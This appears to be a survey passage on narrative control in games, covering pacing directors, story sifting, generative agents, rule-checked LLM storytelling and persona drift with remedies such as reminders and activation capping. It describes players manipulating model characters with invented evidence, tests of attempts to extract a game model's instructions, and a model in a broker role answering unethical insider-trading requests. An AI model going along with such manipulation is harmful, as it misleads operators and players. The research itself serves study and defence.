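A pacing controller changes how much trouble the players face without changing the rules of the world. In the zombie game *Left 4 Dead*, four players fight their way to a safe room while a program called the AI Director controls when more zombies appear. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* explains that the Director estimates each player's "emotional intensity". The estimate rises when the player takes damage or becomes helpless, or when a zombie dies nearby. It falls over time unless zombies are attacking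 that player.

The Director uses the highest of the four estimates to move through a cycle:

| Phase | Threats | When the phase ends |
|---|---|---|
| Build up | Full | Intensity passes a set peak |
| Sustain peak | Full | After 3 to 5 seconds |
| Peak fade | Minimal | Intensity drops out of the peak range |
| Relax | Minimal | After 30 to 45 seconds, or once the team has moved far enough ahead |

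If zombies corner one player while the other three are unhurt, the estimate for that player alone can push the Director past the peak, and a few seconds later it stops sending new mobs. Zombies that are already attacking continue, so the player may still die. The Director also leaves boss monsters in place, because omitting them upset the pacing too much.

The Director measures only what happens in the game, so a calm player and a terrified one who take the same damage get the same score. It also needed a simpler world. A developer recalls in Kotaku Australia that the game first had an open city, where players were too busy to plan routes and took the fastest path every time. The team replaced the city with a single route, which let them place ambushes ahead of and behind the players.

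*RimWorld*, a game about running a colony, lets players choose their pacing controller, which it calls a storyteller. Cassandra Classic gradually raises the threat, with pauses to recover, while Randy Random paces events much less. Either might send raiders, but which colonists survive depends on the fight.

In a game narrated by a language model, a controller like this could still limit how many enemies the software creates, but not how the model describes them.

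### Story sifting

Most of what happens in a simulation isn't worth telling. According to Emily Short's review, *Curating Simulated Storyworlds (James Ryan)* (2019), Ryan identifies boringness as one of the main problems with simulations. Ryan's *Curating Simulated Storyworlds* (2018) proposed story sifting, which means letting the simulation produce far too many events and then picking out the interesting ones. A sifter searches the log of events and returns those that match a rule for what counts as interesting. In *Felt*, a sifter by Kreminski, Dickinson and Wardrip-Fruin (2019), people write the patterns to look for, and the matches help players find story material in their own games.

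Lessard, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Gold Digging*, tested whether general rules could do this without a person asking for a particular kind of story. Their simulation, Chroniqueur, follows Stone Age clans on an island. After 61 simulated years it had recorded 228,000 events in 27,000 chains, where each event in a chain caused the next. One sifting rule looked for classic dramatic situations, such as revenge for a crime. The other looked for improbable chains. If a chain consists of events $e_1,\dots,e_n$, its improbability depends on the product

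$$P(e_2\mid e_1)\,P(e_3\mid e_2)\cdots P(e_n\mid e_{n-1})$$

where each factor is the probability that one kind of event leads to the next.

One chain the rule returned has nine events. A man called Butch Singleworld goes looking for frogs to feed his family, and a meteorite kills him. At his funeral, a conversation leaves an acquaintance named Jayda attracted to rich people. The chain is certainly improbable, but many readers couldn't see what Jayda's taste in partners had to do with Butch. Multiplying the links' probabilities also favours long chains, whatever they contain. If every link had a probability of one half, a nine-event chain would score 1/256 and a three-event chain 1/4. Lessard and colleagues found that on longer runs, the rule mostly returned very long chains with little narrative interest.

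Lessard and colleagues selected six chains of events, including one that met neither sifting rule, and had both a human writer and GPT-4 turn each into a short story. Twenty-four readers rated the stories, and neither rule had a significant effect on enjoyment. Their favourite was the chain that met neither rule, in which a chief receives a gift of food and confides that she is having an affair. With so few chains and only one for comparison, the test can't rule out a benefit. Lessard and colleagues note that an earlier study by Kreminski and others found some support for choosing unexpected events. They also suspect that their own readers didn't know the simulated world well enough to recognise what was unusual in it.

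The writing mattered too, since the human version of the meteorite story ranked third of the 12 and GPT-4's ranked last. GPT-4 ended its version with a solemn line about hope, while the human writer treated the funeral conversation as slightly comic.

Sifting limits which events an audience hears about, but the simulation can still produce anything its rules allow. Sifting may be enough for a podcast or a written chronicle. It doesn't help an operator whose players are inside the simulation, because those players have already seen the events that a sifter would discard.

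### Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) replaced hand-written rules for behaviour with a language model. They built Smallville, a small town in the style of *The Sims*, and gave each of its 25 residents a one-paragraph description. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the residents' actions and speech.

A resident's experiences would not fit in the model's context window, so the software stores them as sentences in a list called the memory stream. When the resident has to act or speak, it retrieves the memories with the highest scores:

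$$\text{score}=\text{recency}+\text{importance}+\text{relevance}$$

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory. The language model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. For example, it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking out a crush an 8. Relevance measures how closely the memory's meaning matches the current situation. The software then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1.

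Suppose someone asks Isabella, who works at the café, about her Valentine's Day party. Her memory of just seeing that the refrigerator is empty might score $1.0+0.1+0.1=1.2$. Her memory of talking with her friend Maria about the party yesterday might score $0.5+0.6+0.9=2.0$, so it goes to the model first.

Reflection is one of two further steps that add to the memory stream. It starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories, generates questions about them, and writes conclusions that cite particular memories as evidence. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, though they only ever passed each other, whereas with reflection he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

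The model plans each character's day in five to eight parts, then divides them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. When Park and colleagues instead asked the model only what a character named Klaus should do at a given moment, he had lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30, and again at 1:00.

"Generative Agents" simulated a town in which Isabella started with the goal of planning a party and Maria with a crush on Klaus. Nothing else about the event was scripted. Over two game days, 12 other residents heard about the party, and Maria invited Klaus. Five of the 12 came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never planned to go. A user could speak to a resident as an "inner voice", which made the resident more likely to obey, but an author who needed all 12 guests to attend could not guarantee it.

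To test the architecture, Park and colleagues interviewed the residents and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They compared the full version with versions that lacked some of its parts, and with answers that crowdworkers wrote in character:

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
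| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without memories, plans or reflections | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the last two rows. The reduced versions answered questions about a life that the full version had produced, so the test did not show how a town would develop without the removed parts. It also measured whether answers seemed believable, not whether residents stayed within an author's limits.

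Some errors came from memory. Tom knew what he meant to discuss at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that evidently came from the model's training. Other errors came from the model's politeness. Isabella rarely turned down anyone's ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later said she was very interested in literature, which had not been part of her character. Park and colleagues saw this drift within two game days, and later experiments have run societies of language model agents for days or weeks.

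Context windows are much larger than they were in 2023, so a current model could process far more of a resident's history at once. That weakens one reason for the retrieval step, but Park and colleagues gave another reason for it, that a full memory stream can distract the model.

### Actions that no rule anticipates

Rule-based characters and language model agents go wrong in different ways when a bathroom is occupied. Evans and Short describe a character in *The Sims* who wants to use an occupied bathroom. He can't enter, but he may keep choosing the same action indefinitely, much like Joe Bear. In Smallville, the college dorm had a bathroom for one person, and some agents walked in while someone else was using it. They also entered shops that had closed for the day. Park and colleagues suggest describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would make the mistake less likely, though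 only a precondition that the room be empty would rule it out.

*Prom Week* has 39 social moves and 18 characters. If we ignore preconditions and third parties, there are $39\times18\times17=11{,}934$ ways to choose a move, the character who makes it and the character who receives it, and more than 142 million sequences of two moves. There are too many stories for an author to read, but the author can check what each of the 39 moves does. An event that no move can cause, such as a character burning down the school, can't happen in any story.

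A Smallville resident's action is a phrase, such as "making espresso for a customer". The software prompts the model to choose a known place that suits the action, then to describe what happens to any object involved, so the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The map and the list of places are finite, but the possible actions and effects are not. If a resident decides to hide stolen ballots in the coffee machine, no rule determines whether they fit or whether anyone can still make coffee, so the model has to make up both answers.

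Generative agents' record of the past is also open-ended. CiF changes its social history only when a move or rule with a defined effect takes place. Park and colleagues, however, warn that a carefully worded conversation might persuade one of their agents of an event that never happened, and the agent could then act on that false memory.

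## Placing a language model inside a rule-based world

In Smallville, only the language model could determine whether stolen ballots fit inside a coffee machine. In a hybrid system, an ordinary program keeps the world state and controls every change to it, so the model no longer determines such things. The model still interprets what the player types and writes the prose.

Suppose a player called Emma wants to get into a locked garden and types "I smash the lock with the big hammer". The turn then has five steps:

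1. The program gives the model the world state, Emma's sentence and a list of the operations that exist.
2. The model proposes an operation, in this case unlocking the garden.
3. The program checks the preconditions, for example that the garden is locked and that Emma has the hammer.
4. If they hold, the program applies the operation's effects. Otherwise, the world state stays as it was.
5. The model describes the result.

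The author doesn't have to foresee every way of getting past a lock. The model matches each sentence to an operation, so using a hammer and using a key can both lead to the same one.

### Eight players and a turtle

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, tested a system of this kind with eight players. The only changes it allowed were moving an object, unblocking a place and moving the player. In one scenario, Emma has to find her turtle in the locked garden and carry it to the kitchen. In the other, a gaucho with magical powers has to put out a wall of fire and solve a riddle to reach a prisoner. Half the group played in English and half in Spanish, using either Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B, both from 2024.

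All eight players finished both scenarios. Góngora and colleagues checked every turn by hand and found 30 errors in the model's proposals. Fifteen were harmless and occurred because Emma calls her turtle Hojita. The model sometimes proposed moving "Hojita", and the program rejected the move because it had no object with that name. Another eight errors came from the program, mostly because it always moved objects before the player. A player who typed that she was going to the kitchen to put the turtle down could not do both in one turn.

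Two other errors were more serious. The model accepted wrong answers to the riddle, so the program opened the prisoner's cell. The world state contained the right answer, but the program let the model judge the player's answer. A precondition comparing the two would have kept the cell shut, though it might also have rejected a right answer in unexpected wording. In the turtle scenario, one player bypassed the lock by climbing through a window mentioned in the kitchen's description. Góngora and colleagues welcome this as creativity, but an author who needed players to open the lock would have to write a rule about the window.

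### Narration that goes beyond the world state

Preconditions control what becomes true in the world state, but not what the model narrates. The turtle game prompts the model to narrate "without making up details not included in the world state", but the program doesn't check whether it does. The model also writes its narration in the same reply as its proposed changes, before the program has checked them, so it could write that Hojita is safely in the kitchen even if the program then rejects the move.

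An invented detail causes more trouble once a player acts on it. If the narration mentions a spare key under the doormat, the player will probably reach for it. The program can then reject the action, contradicting what the player just read, or add the key, letting an invented detail change the plot. For the most important facts, the program can print fixed text, as Drama Llama does with its stage directions.

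### Three drama managers for one story

*Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues, 2026) compares three hybrid drama managers on the same story, a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. All three use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to match the player's sentence to an existing operation. If nothing matches, the model writes a new operation with preconditions and effects. The program applies the new operation if its preconditions hold and keeps it available for the rest of the session.

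The open manager normally carries out the player's action but sometimes triggers a random event instead. The repair manager does the same until the story reaches a dead end, where no operation is possible, and then searches for events that lead back towards an ending. After the player acts, the character manager gives the wolf, Red Riding Hood and her grandmother a turn each. On each turn, a language model given that character's motives decides whether to trigger an event, propose a new one or wait.

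The repair manager's method is Monte Carlo tree search. At a dead end, the language model suggests several plausible next events, and the program turns them into operations. It then continues the story at random from each one, scoring 1 if any continuation reaches an ending and 0 if none does. The search repeats this many times. When it has to choose between branches it has already tried, it takes the one with the highest value of

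$$\frac{R}{N}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the branch, $R$ is the branch's total score, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the point it starts from. The first term favours branches that have led to endings, the second favours branches with few tries, and $c$ sets the balance. When the search is over, the manager plays out the most promising sequence. If the hunter has killed the wolf too early, for instance, it might add a neighbour who brings the grandmother her cake.

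GPT-5 mini also played the hunter, in 100 sessions with each manager. Clerc and colleagues scored every session from 0 to 1 on four properties:

| Property | What it measures | Open | Repair | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | Share of the player's proposals applied unchanged | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Manager's control | Share of operations that are system events, and share of proposals that an event overrode | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
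| Author intent | Share of the author's key scenes reached, and share of operations that the author wrote | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | Share of sessions that reached an ending, and share of turns whose operation passed its check | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the completion rate, the share of sessions that reached an ending, from 0.52 to 0.80. That gain is too large to be chance with 100 sessions per condition. Agency fell from 0.44 to 0.27 because the manager fills dead ends with its own events. Author intent, which measures how closely a story follows the author's plan, hardly changed, which makes sense because the search rewards any route to an ending, even one that skips the author's scenes.

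The character manager scored highest on player agency, although Clerc and colleagues had expected it to restrict the player. It scored highest because the characters' events follow the player's action and never replace it. But the measure counts only accepted actions, so a hunter whose every action succeeds would still score 1 if the other characters immediately undid them all.

The character manager's score for author intent is very low, at 0.04, partly because of how the measure works. If the author wrote five of a session's ten operations, the author's share is 0.5. If the characters then add 20 generated events, the share falls to 5/30, or about 0.17, even if the author would have liked all of them. The rest of the drop probably reflects a real departure from the author's intent. If the score is a plain average of its two rates, 0.04 means that sessions reached at most 8% of the author's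 key scenes.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. Clerc and colleagues stopped at about 100 sessions because each new one was moving the averages by less than 0.005. But one more session can never move an average over 100 sessions by more than about 0.01, so this is little evidence that the averages are precise. Scores varied widely between sessions, and the difference between robustness scores of 0.58 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance. The experiment also used only one story and no human players.

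### Whether generated operations reopen the story space

An author who writes a closed list of operations knows everything that can happen. If a model writes new operations during play, the author seems to lose that knowledge. The program still checks each new operation's preconditions, but the model wrote those too.

Suppose the hunter's player types "I take a healing potion out of my bag". If the model lists "the potion is in the bag" as a precondition, the program finds no such fact and rejects the action. If the model lists no preconditions, the program accepts the action, because the empty set is a subset of every world state. An operation with no preconditions could also bring the wolf back to life. The check guarantees that the record of facts follows from the operations applied, but not that those operations comply with the author's rules.

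The check does stop some operations. If the robustness score is also a plain average, the open manager's chosen operation passed its check in about 64% of turns and failed in the rest.

Clerc and colleagues provide a more direct test in their companion paper on the narrative paradox, using the same story and model. They compare three managers, each run for 100 simulated sessions. The first generates new operations. The second accepts only actions the author wrote, and usually triggers an event when the player tries anything else. The third also blocks any action that would lead to a dead end.

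| Measure | Generates operations | Author's operations only | Also blocks dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's proposals accepted | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Operations that were events | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Author's key scene reached | 0.42 | 0.61 | Guaranteed by design |
| Sessions completed | 0.41 | 0.88 | Guaranteed by design |

The results support the objection. Without generation, 88% of sessions reached an ending, compared with fewer than half with it, and the key scene, the rescue from the wolf's belly, happened more often. Some of that gain may come from the scripted events that the second manager uses to move the story on when the player proposes something unexpected. But the second manager also rejected almost nine in ten of the player's proposals, which few people would put up with for long in a game that invites them to type anything.

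There are options between these two. An author could write conditions that no generated operation may break, such as "the dead stay dead", and have the program test the resulting state before accepting it. The third manager already does this for dead ends. A person can also review what the model adds, as in *Reconstructing Persistent Worlds from Narratives for Narrative-Grounded Interactive Experiences* (2026), where a model fills in details that a story leaves out and someone verifies each addition before it enters the world. This is practical before play but not while a player is waiting. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) instead relies on a language model to judge whether an interaction has changed the world and, if so, to rewrite the whole description of its state. The prompt includes an instruction to be conservative, but no program enforces it.

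### Limiting what a character knows

A mystery depends on the order in which the player learns things, so its author may care more about what a character reveals than about what happens. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (Rahmati and Zhao, 2026) presents a game in which the player questions Adrian Gale, the suspect in a missing-person case. The author's clues form a tree, and most become available only after the clue above them has been revealed.

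Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B handle each question. The first picks the available clue that best fits the question, or none. The second writes Gale's reply using that clue. The third checks whether the reply conveyed the clue, and if so, the program marks it as revealed and makes the clues below it available. When the player links two clues that contradict each other, Gale concedes in prewritten dialogue and the game moves to its next phase. He confesses after the fourth phase.

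Thirty-three people played the version with the tree for 20 minutes. They also spent 20 minutes with a version that had no tree, only one model with a similar story in its prompt. Gale confessed to 10 of the 33 in the single-model version. One player got the confession by inventing GPS evidence, and another by posing as his lawyer. The tree protected the secret in the other version, where nobody got a confession, because the model writing Gale's replies is never given a clue before that clue's turn. But nobody found more than three contradictions in that version, so no player had earned the confession, and the test doesn't show that a player can win.

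The tree also reduced serious inventions, such as alibis that the author never wrote, from 17.80% of replies to 6.27%. Rahmati and Zhao excluded harmless background details from these figures. Their breakdown implies that false alibis fell from 88 to 13, but replies accepting a false claim by the player rose from 2 to 7. In one case, a player pretended to be Rachel, the missing woman, and Gale replied that she was standing right in front of him. The tree controls which clues the model receives, but it doesn't filter what the player says. A prompt in Ma and colleagues' benchmark addresses this by telling the model not to accept facts, relationships or resources that a player has made up.

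Players complained most often that Gale volunteered information for no reason. Once the first model picked a clue, the second had to fit it into that reply, even if the question barely related to it. Dramamancer loosens this constraint by letting the model take several lines to reach an authored outcome. Still, players reported a clearer sense of progress with the tree, though this may be due as much to the board that displayed their clues.

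### Directors and actors

Some systems use a second language model, instead of a program, to keep characters on course. In *IBSEN* (2024), a director model writes a storyline and instructs the models that play the characters. If a human player joins in and changes what happens, the director writes a new storyline. The test script, which a professional theatre writer adapted from *Hedda Gabler*, has Hedda hold a press conference about the death of Eilert Lövborg. *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the player and has the characters adjust their reactions to what the player seems to want.

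*OPEN-THEATRE* compares several arrangements on three scripts, adapted from *Detective Conan*, *Harry Potter* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Language models with ten different personalities acted as players, from cooperative to aggressive, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5. With a memory system switched on, the results were:

| Arrangement | Consistent characters | Coordination between characters | Following the plot | Seconds per turn |
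|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model plays everyone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Director and one model per character | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 40.6 |
| Director and one model for all characters | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 25.0 |

The arrangement without a director followed the plot best. Using separate models made the characters more distinct, but each model had incomplete information about the other characters' knowledge and actions, and the director's instructions did not make up for this. Because models served as both the players and the judge, the smaller differences between arrangements deserve little weight. A director may still be worth having to make the characters more distinct, but no program checks whether the actor models follow its instructions.

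### Checking what the player types

*PANGeA* (Buongiorno, Klinkert and colleagues, 2024) is designed to catch unsuitable input before it affects the story. A language model first writes rules for the game from a designer's brief. During play, the model decides, yes or no, whether the player's text breaks a rule. If so, it identifies the rule and writes a correction in character. For example, if a detective in 1920 reaches for a laptop, the suspect might give a puzzled answer.

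The tests covered ten game scenarios and two broad kinds of bad input. Off-topic input didn't fit the scenario's period, place or genre. Cheating included taking control of other characters, breaking the world's physics and trying to extract the model's instructions. The checks raised the share of correct responses from 28% to 98% for Llama 3 8B, a small model, and from 71% to 99% for GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote the bad input and judged the responses, but its judgments matched those of 30 game design experts on 79 of 80 examples.

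All of the test input was out of scope, however, so a system that rejected everything a player typed would have scored close to 100%. The study gives no false-positive rate, which matters in a game where most players are trying to play along. Buongiorno and colleagues say they designed the checks for earnest players who stray by accident, and that determined players may still get past them.

### Adventure graphs

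*Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, 2025) presents *ChatRPG v3*, a system designed to run published adventures for a single player. One model converts the adventure into a graph of plot milestones, with conditions for moving between them, such as "Has the player defeated the wolf?" During play, a second model, the Examiner, classifies each player action as allowed, conditionally allowed or disallowed. A third updates the graph, a fourth narrates, and a fifth records details about people and places. The graph resembles a planner's record of which events must come first, but language models determine whether its conditions are met.

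Twelve people each spent about 75 minutes playing through an adventure about rats in a brewery cellar. Jørgensen and Tharmabalan checked each game for up to 19 things that had to happen or appear as written, and 218 of the 224 applicable checks passed. Everyone reached the ending, but only half found an optional room with a well. The study didn't include a comparison with a model that just had the adventure in its prompt, so it's hard to tell how much the graph contributed.

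Players of the previous version, which had no fixed plot, had rated their autonomy at 2.67 on a scale from −3 to 3. The new players gave 2.03. The groups were different, but a drop is what one would expect from a game that sometimes refuses. How it refuses also matters. Jørgensen and Tharmabalan had the players try to derail three scenes and rate four possible responses to each attempt:

| Response to the player's action | Average rating (−3 to 3) |
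|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −2.03 |
| More information about the situation | 1.67 |
| Another character objects | 1.94 |
| A vision of what the action would lead to | 2.19 |

All four keep the plot where the author wants it, so players seem to be irritated mostly by not being given a reason. One player accepted being unable to summon a fire giant because the game explained that the character knew only low-level magic.

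The Examiner checks the player's actions but not the narrator's prose. Jørgensen and Tharmabalan argue that checking the prose would add little, since both models work from the same information. But they report that the game sometimes named important characters before the story had introduced them. A program could catch that mistake without any judgement by searching each reply for names the player hasn't learned yet.

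## How characters drift in long conversations

Persona drift is a gradual change in a character's personality, such as a gruff innkeeper becoming a little friendlier every ten minutes. A program can catch a character who mentions a name too early, but drift is much harder to detect. It can go in either direction. A villain may become polite and helpful, or a plain assistant may gradually take on a role that nobody assigned to it.

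### Measuring drift

Researchers usually measure drift by asking the character the same questions at intervals and comparing the later answers with the first ones. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) use three questions: what values guide the character's decisions, how the character copes with stress, and what motivates them "at this stage of your life". They ask these in a separate copy of the conversation so that the questions don't affect the original dialogue.

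An embedding model then turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $u$ is the list for the first answer and $v_t$ is the list for the answer at turn $t$, then

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1-\frac{u\cdot v_t}{\|u\|\,\|v_t\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Drift is 0 when the lists point the same way and grows as their meanings diverge.

Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the embedding of the innkeeper's first answer is $(0.8, 0.6)$, that of the answer at turn 5 is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that of the answer at turn 10 is $(0, 1)$. Each vector has length 1, so the cosines with the first answer are $0.48+0.48=0.96$ at turn 5 and $0.6$ at turn 10. Subtracting these from 1 gives a drift of 0.04 and 0.40.

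Luo and Laban also calculate the area under the drift curve, which adds up drift over the whole conversation. With straight lines between the measurements, the innkeeper's area is

$$5\times\frac{0+0.04}{2}+5\times\frac{0.04+0.40}{2}=1.2$$

An innkeeper who reached 0.40 at turn 5 and stayed there would have an area of 3.0. Both end equally far from where they started, but the second spends much more of the conversation out of character.

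The baseline is the character's own first answer, so an innkeeper who is cheerful throughout scores zero for drift, even if the author asked for a gruff one. Interviews can also miss changes in behaviour. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept answering direct questions in character but acted less in character in ordinary conversation.

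### Instructions that lose weight

The best-known explanation for drift is attention decay, which Kenneth Li and colleagues suggested in a 2024 study. A model weighs all the text in its context window when it produces the next word, and the share of that weight given to the opening instructions shrinks as the conversation gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues had copies of LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds. Models that talk to each other also tend to become more alike.

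*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. The researchers copied a session at some point, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded it. A model typically denies having preferences in a fresh chat, but may pick Python deep into a session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. To help separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers also asked the same questions after equally long meaningless filler.

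Twenty-three models from 10 organisations were given the text of one 1,242-turn session. Seventeen scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler text, so something in the content was affecting them. In a closer look at four Anthropic models, three had drifted within 25 steps of the agent's work, and the fourth hadn't drifted after 1,500.

Coding tools regularly shorten the conversation by replacing its older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. This makes the context window less crowded, but an operator can't count on it to bring a character back. In the 1,242-turn session, compaction increased drift about as often as it reduced it. Across 169 compactions in 57 sessions, tested on Claude Sonnet 5, drift fell by an average of 0.03 points. That model's drift averaged only about 0.17 points to begin with, and the margin of error is wide enough that compaction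 could have removed over two-fifths of it.

The size of the drift is less certain than its existence. All 23 models read a session that Claude had produced, so part of what Ding and colleagues measured is how readily other models pick up Claude's manner. The result also depends on which model does the scoring. For Claude Sonnet 5, the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to +0.17, where a negative figure means no drift. Newer models varied widely in tests added in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

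### The influence of the other speaker

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. They recorded activations from three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as each answered questions in 275 roles and as the default assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is. Consultants and reviewers are near the assistant end, and bards, ghosts and hermits are near the other.

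Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another model playing the user. All three models drifted only slightly from the assistant in coding and writing help, but much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical talk about AI and self-awareness.

The user's latest message predicted well where the next reply would fall, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Much of this drift therefore looks like adaptation to what the user has just typed, although earlier turns also shape what the user types. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice all pushed the models away from the assistant character.

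Practical questions pulled the models back toward the assistant. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests in that role. After enough ordinary questions that called for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. A player who keeps asking a pirate captain how to tie knots might unintentionally bring the assistant back in much the same way.

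### The pull of the trained default

Developers train models to be helpful assistants, so any other character differs somewhat from the model's habits. Luo and Laban give an example in which one model plays a client worried about money and another plays an adviser. The client asks for help with savings and investments. On its next turn, it asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and by turn 13 it is offering emotional support.

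Luo and Laban suggest that training and message labels both contribute to this. Chat software marks each message as coming from the "user" or the "assistant", which may not fit a conversation between two models. Luo and Laban relabelled the history so that each model saw its own lines as "self" and the other's as "partner". Human reviewers found a speaker taking over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The words of the conversation hadn't changed, which is good evidence that labels contribute to role swaps. The effect on other drift was modest, with scores on the cosine measure falling by at most 0.042.

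*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a software fault that gave a cleaner view of the default character. An agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, had begun to talk about Paul as somebody else. The software sent Paul's persona to the model when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the earlier conversation was still there. Fraile Navarro recreated the fault using automated check-in messages, followed by a message from a person. None of 20 sessions went wrong when the software sent the persona on every turn, compared with 37 of 40 when it sent the persona only at the start. Sending the persona again restored Paul in all ten sessions that tested this.

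Increasing the number of check-ins from 1 to 15 didn't make failure more likely, which is further evidence against length as the main cause. Earlier conversation could also sustain the character for a while, even without the persona. None of 20 sessions failed when they followed a conversation with a person that showed a lot of Paul's personality.

When Paul did disappear, the model went back to being Claude. This was easy to miss because the replies seemed normal in ten sessions where the person's message didn't mention Paul by name. When asked directly who was speaking, the model identified itself as Claude in all ten. This is a missing persona more than a gradual drift, but it shows what a model tends to revert to without one. Operators can easily check whether their software sends the persona on every turn.

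### Reminders and their timing

A character can fade even when the persona is sent on every turn, as happened in an experiment by Leins and colleagues, where the persona stayed in the model's instructions throughout. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, in which a model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. After every four turns, all four models rated the student's recent behaviour on a psychological scale from 0 to 54, where a higher score means more visible symptoms.

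The researchers compared no reminder with a two-sentence reminder, a repeat of the full persona, and a specific correction. For the correction, another model read the recent ratings and wrote a short instruction about whatever had drifted from the persona. For the innkeeper, the model might write that he has started thanking people and should answer the next question in as few words as possible. Some reminders came on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting value.

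| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after reminders could begin. The last row still shows a drop of almost eight points because most of that drop came before then.

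Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. Leins and colleagues point out that such a system can react only after the character has slipped. Each reminder also applied to only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across those without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. Repeating the whole persona often is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator with a simple set-up.

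The 87% figure warrants more caution. The model that wrote the corrections saw ratings on the same 18 items that Leins and colleagues used to measure success, so it could tailor its corrections to those items. They also didn't test specific corrections on a fixed schedule. Specific corrections still seem sensible, because "you have become too talkative" gives a model more information than "remember your persona" does.

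Ding and colleagues got stronger results with a single short exchange, which they call an anchor. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and in a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the effect lasted at least 20 turns. But the anchor describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and the test questions are about its preferences, so the anchor practically supplies the answers. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting units, also raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit evidently comes from any tidy interruption.

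Developers can also train models for consistency. Leins and colleagues report that Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for staying in character over many turns, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. That figure and the ones in the table measure different things, so they don't show which method works better. Training requires access to the model's weights, which studios that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

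### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues' remedy also needs access to the model's internals. They call it activation capping, and it sets a minimum position along the Assistant Axis. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model, $v$ is the direction of the axis (with length 1), and $\tau$ is the minimum, the program replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

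Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position along the axis. Suppose the minimum is 5. If the position is 7, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 2, then $\min(2-5,0)=-3$, so the program adds $3v$ and moves the position back up to 5. The parts of the activations that don't lie along the axis stay the same.

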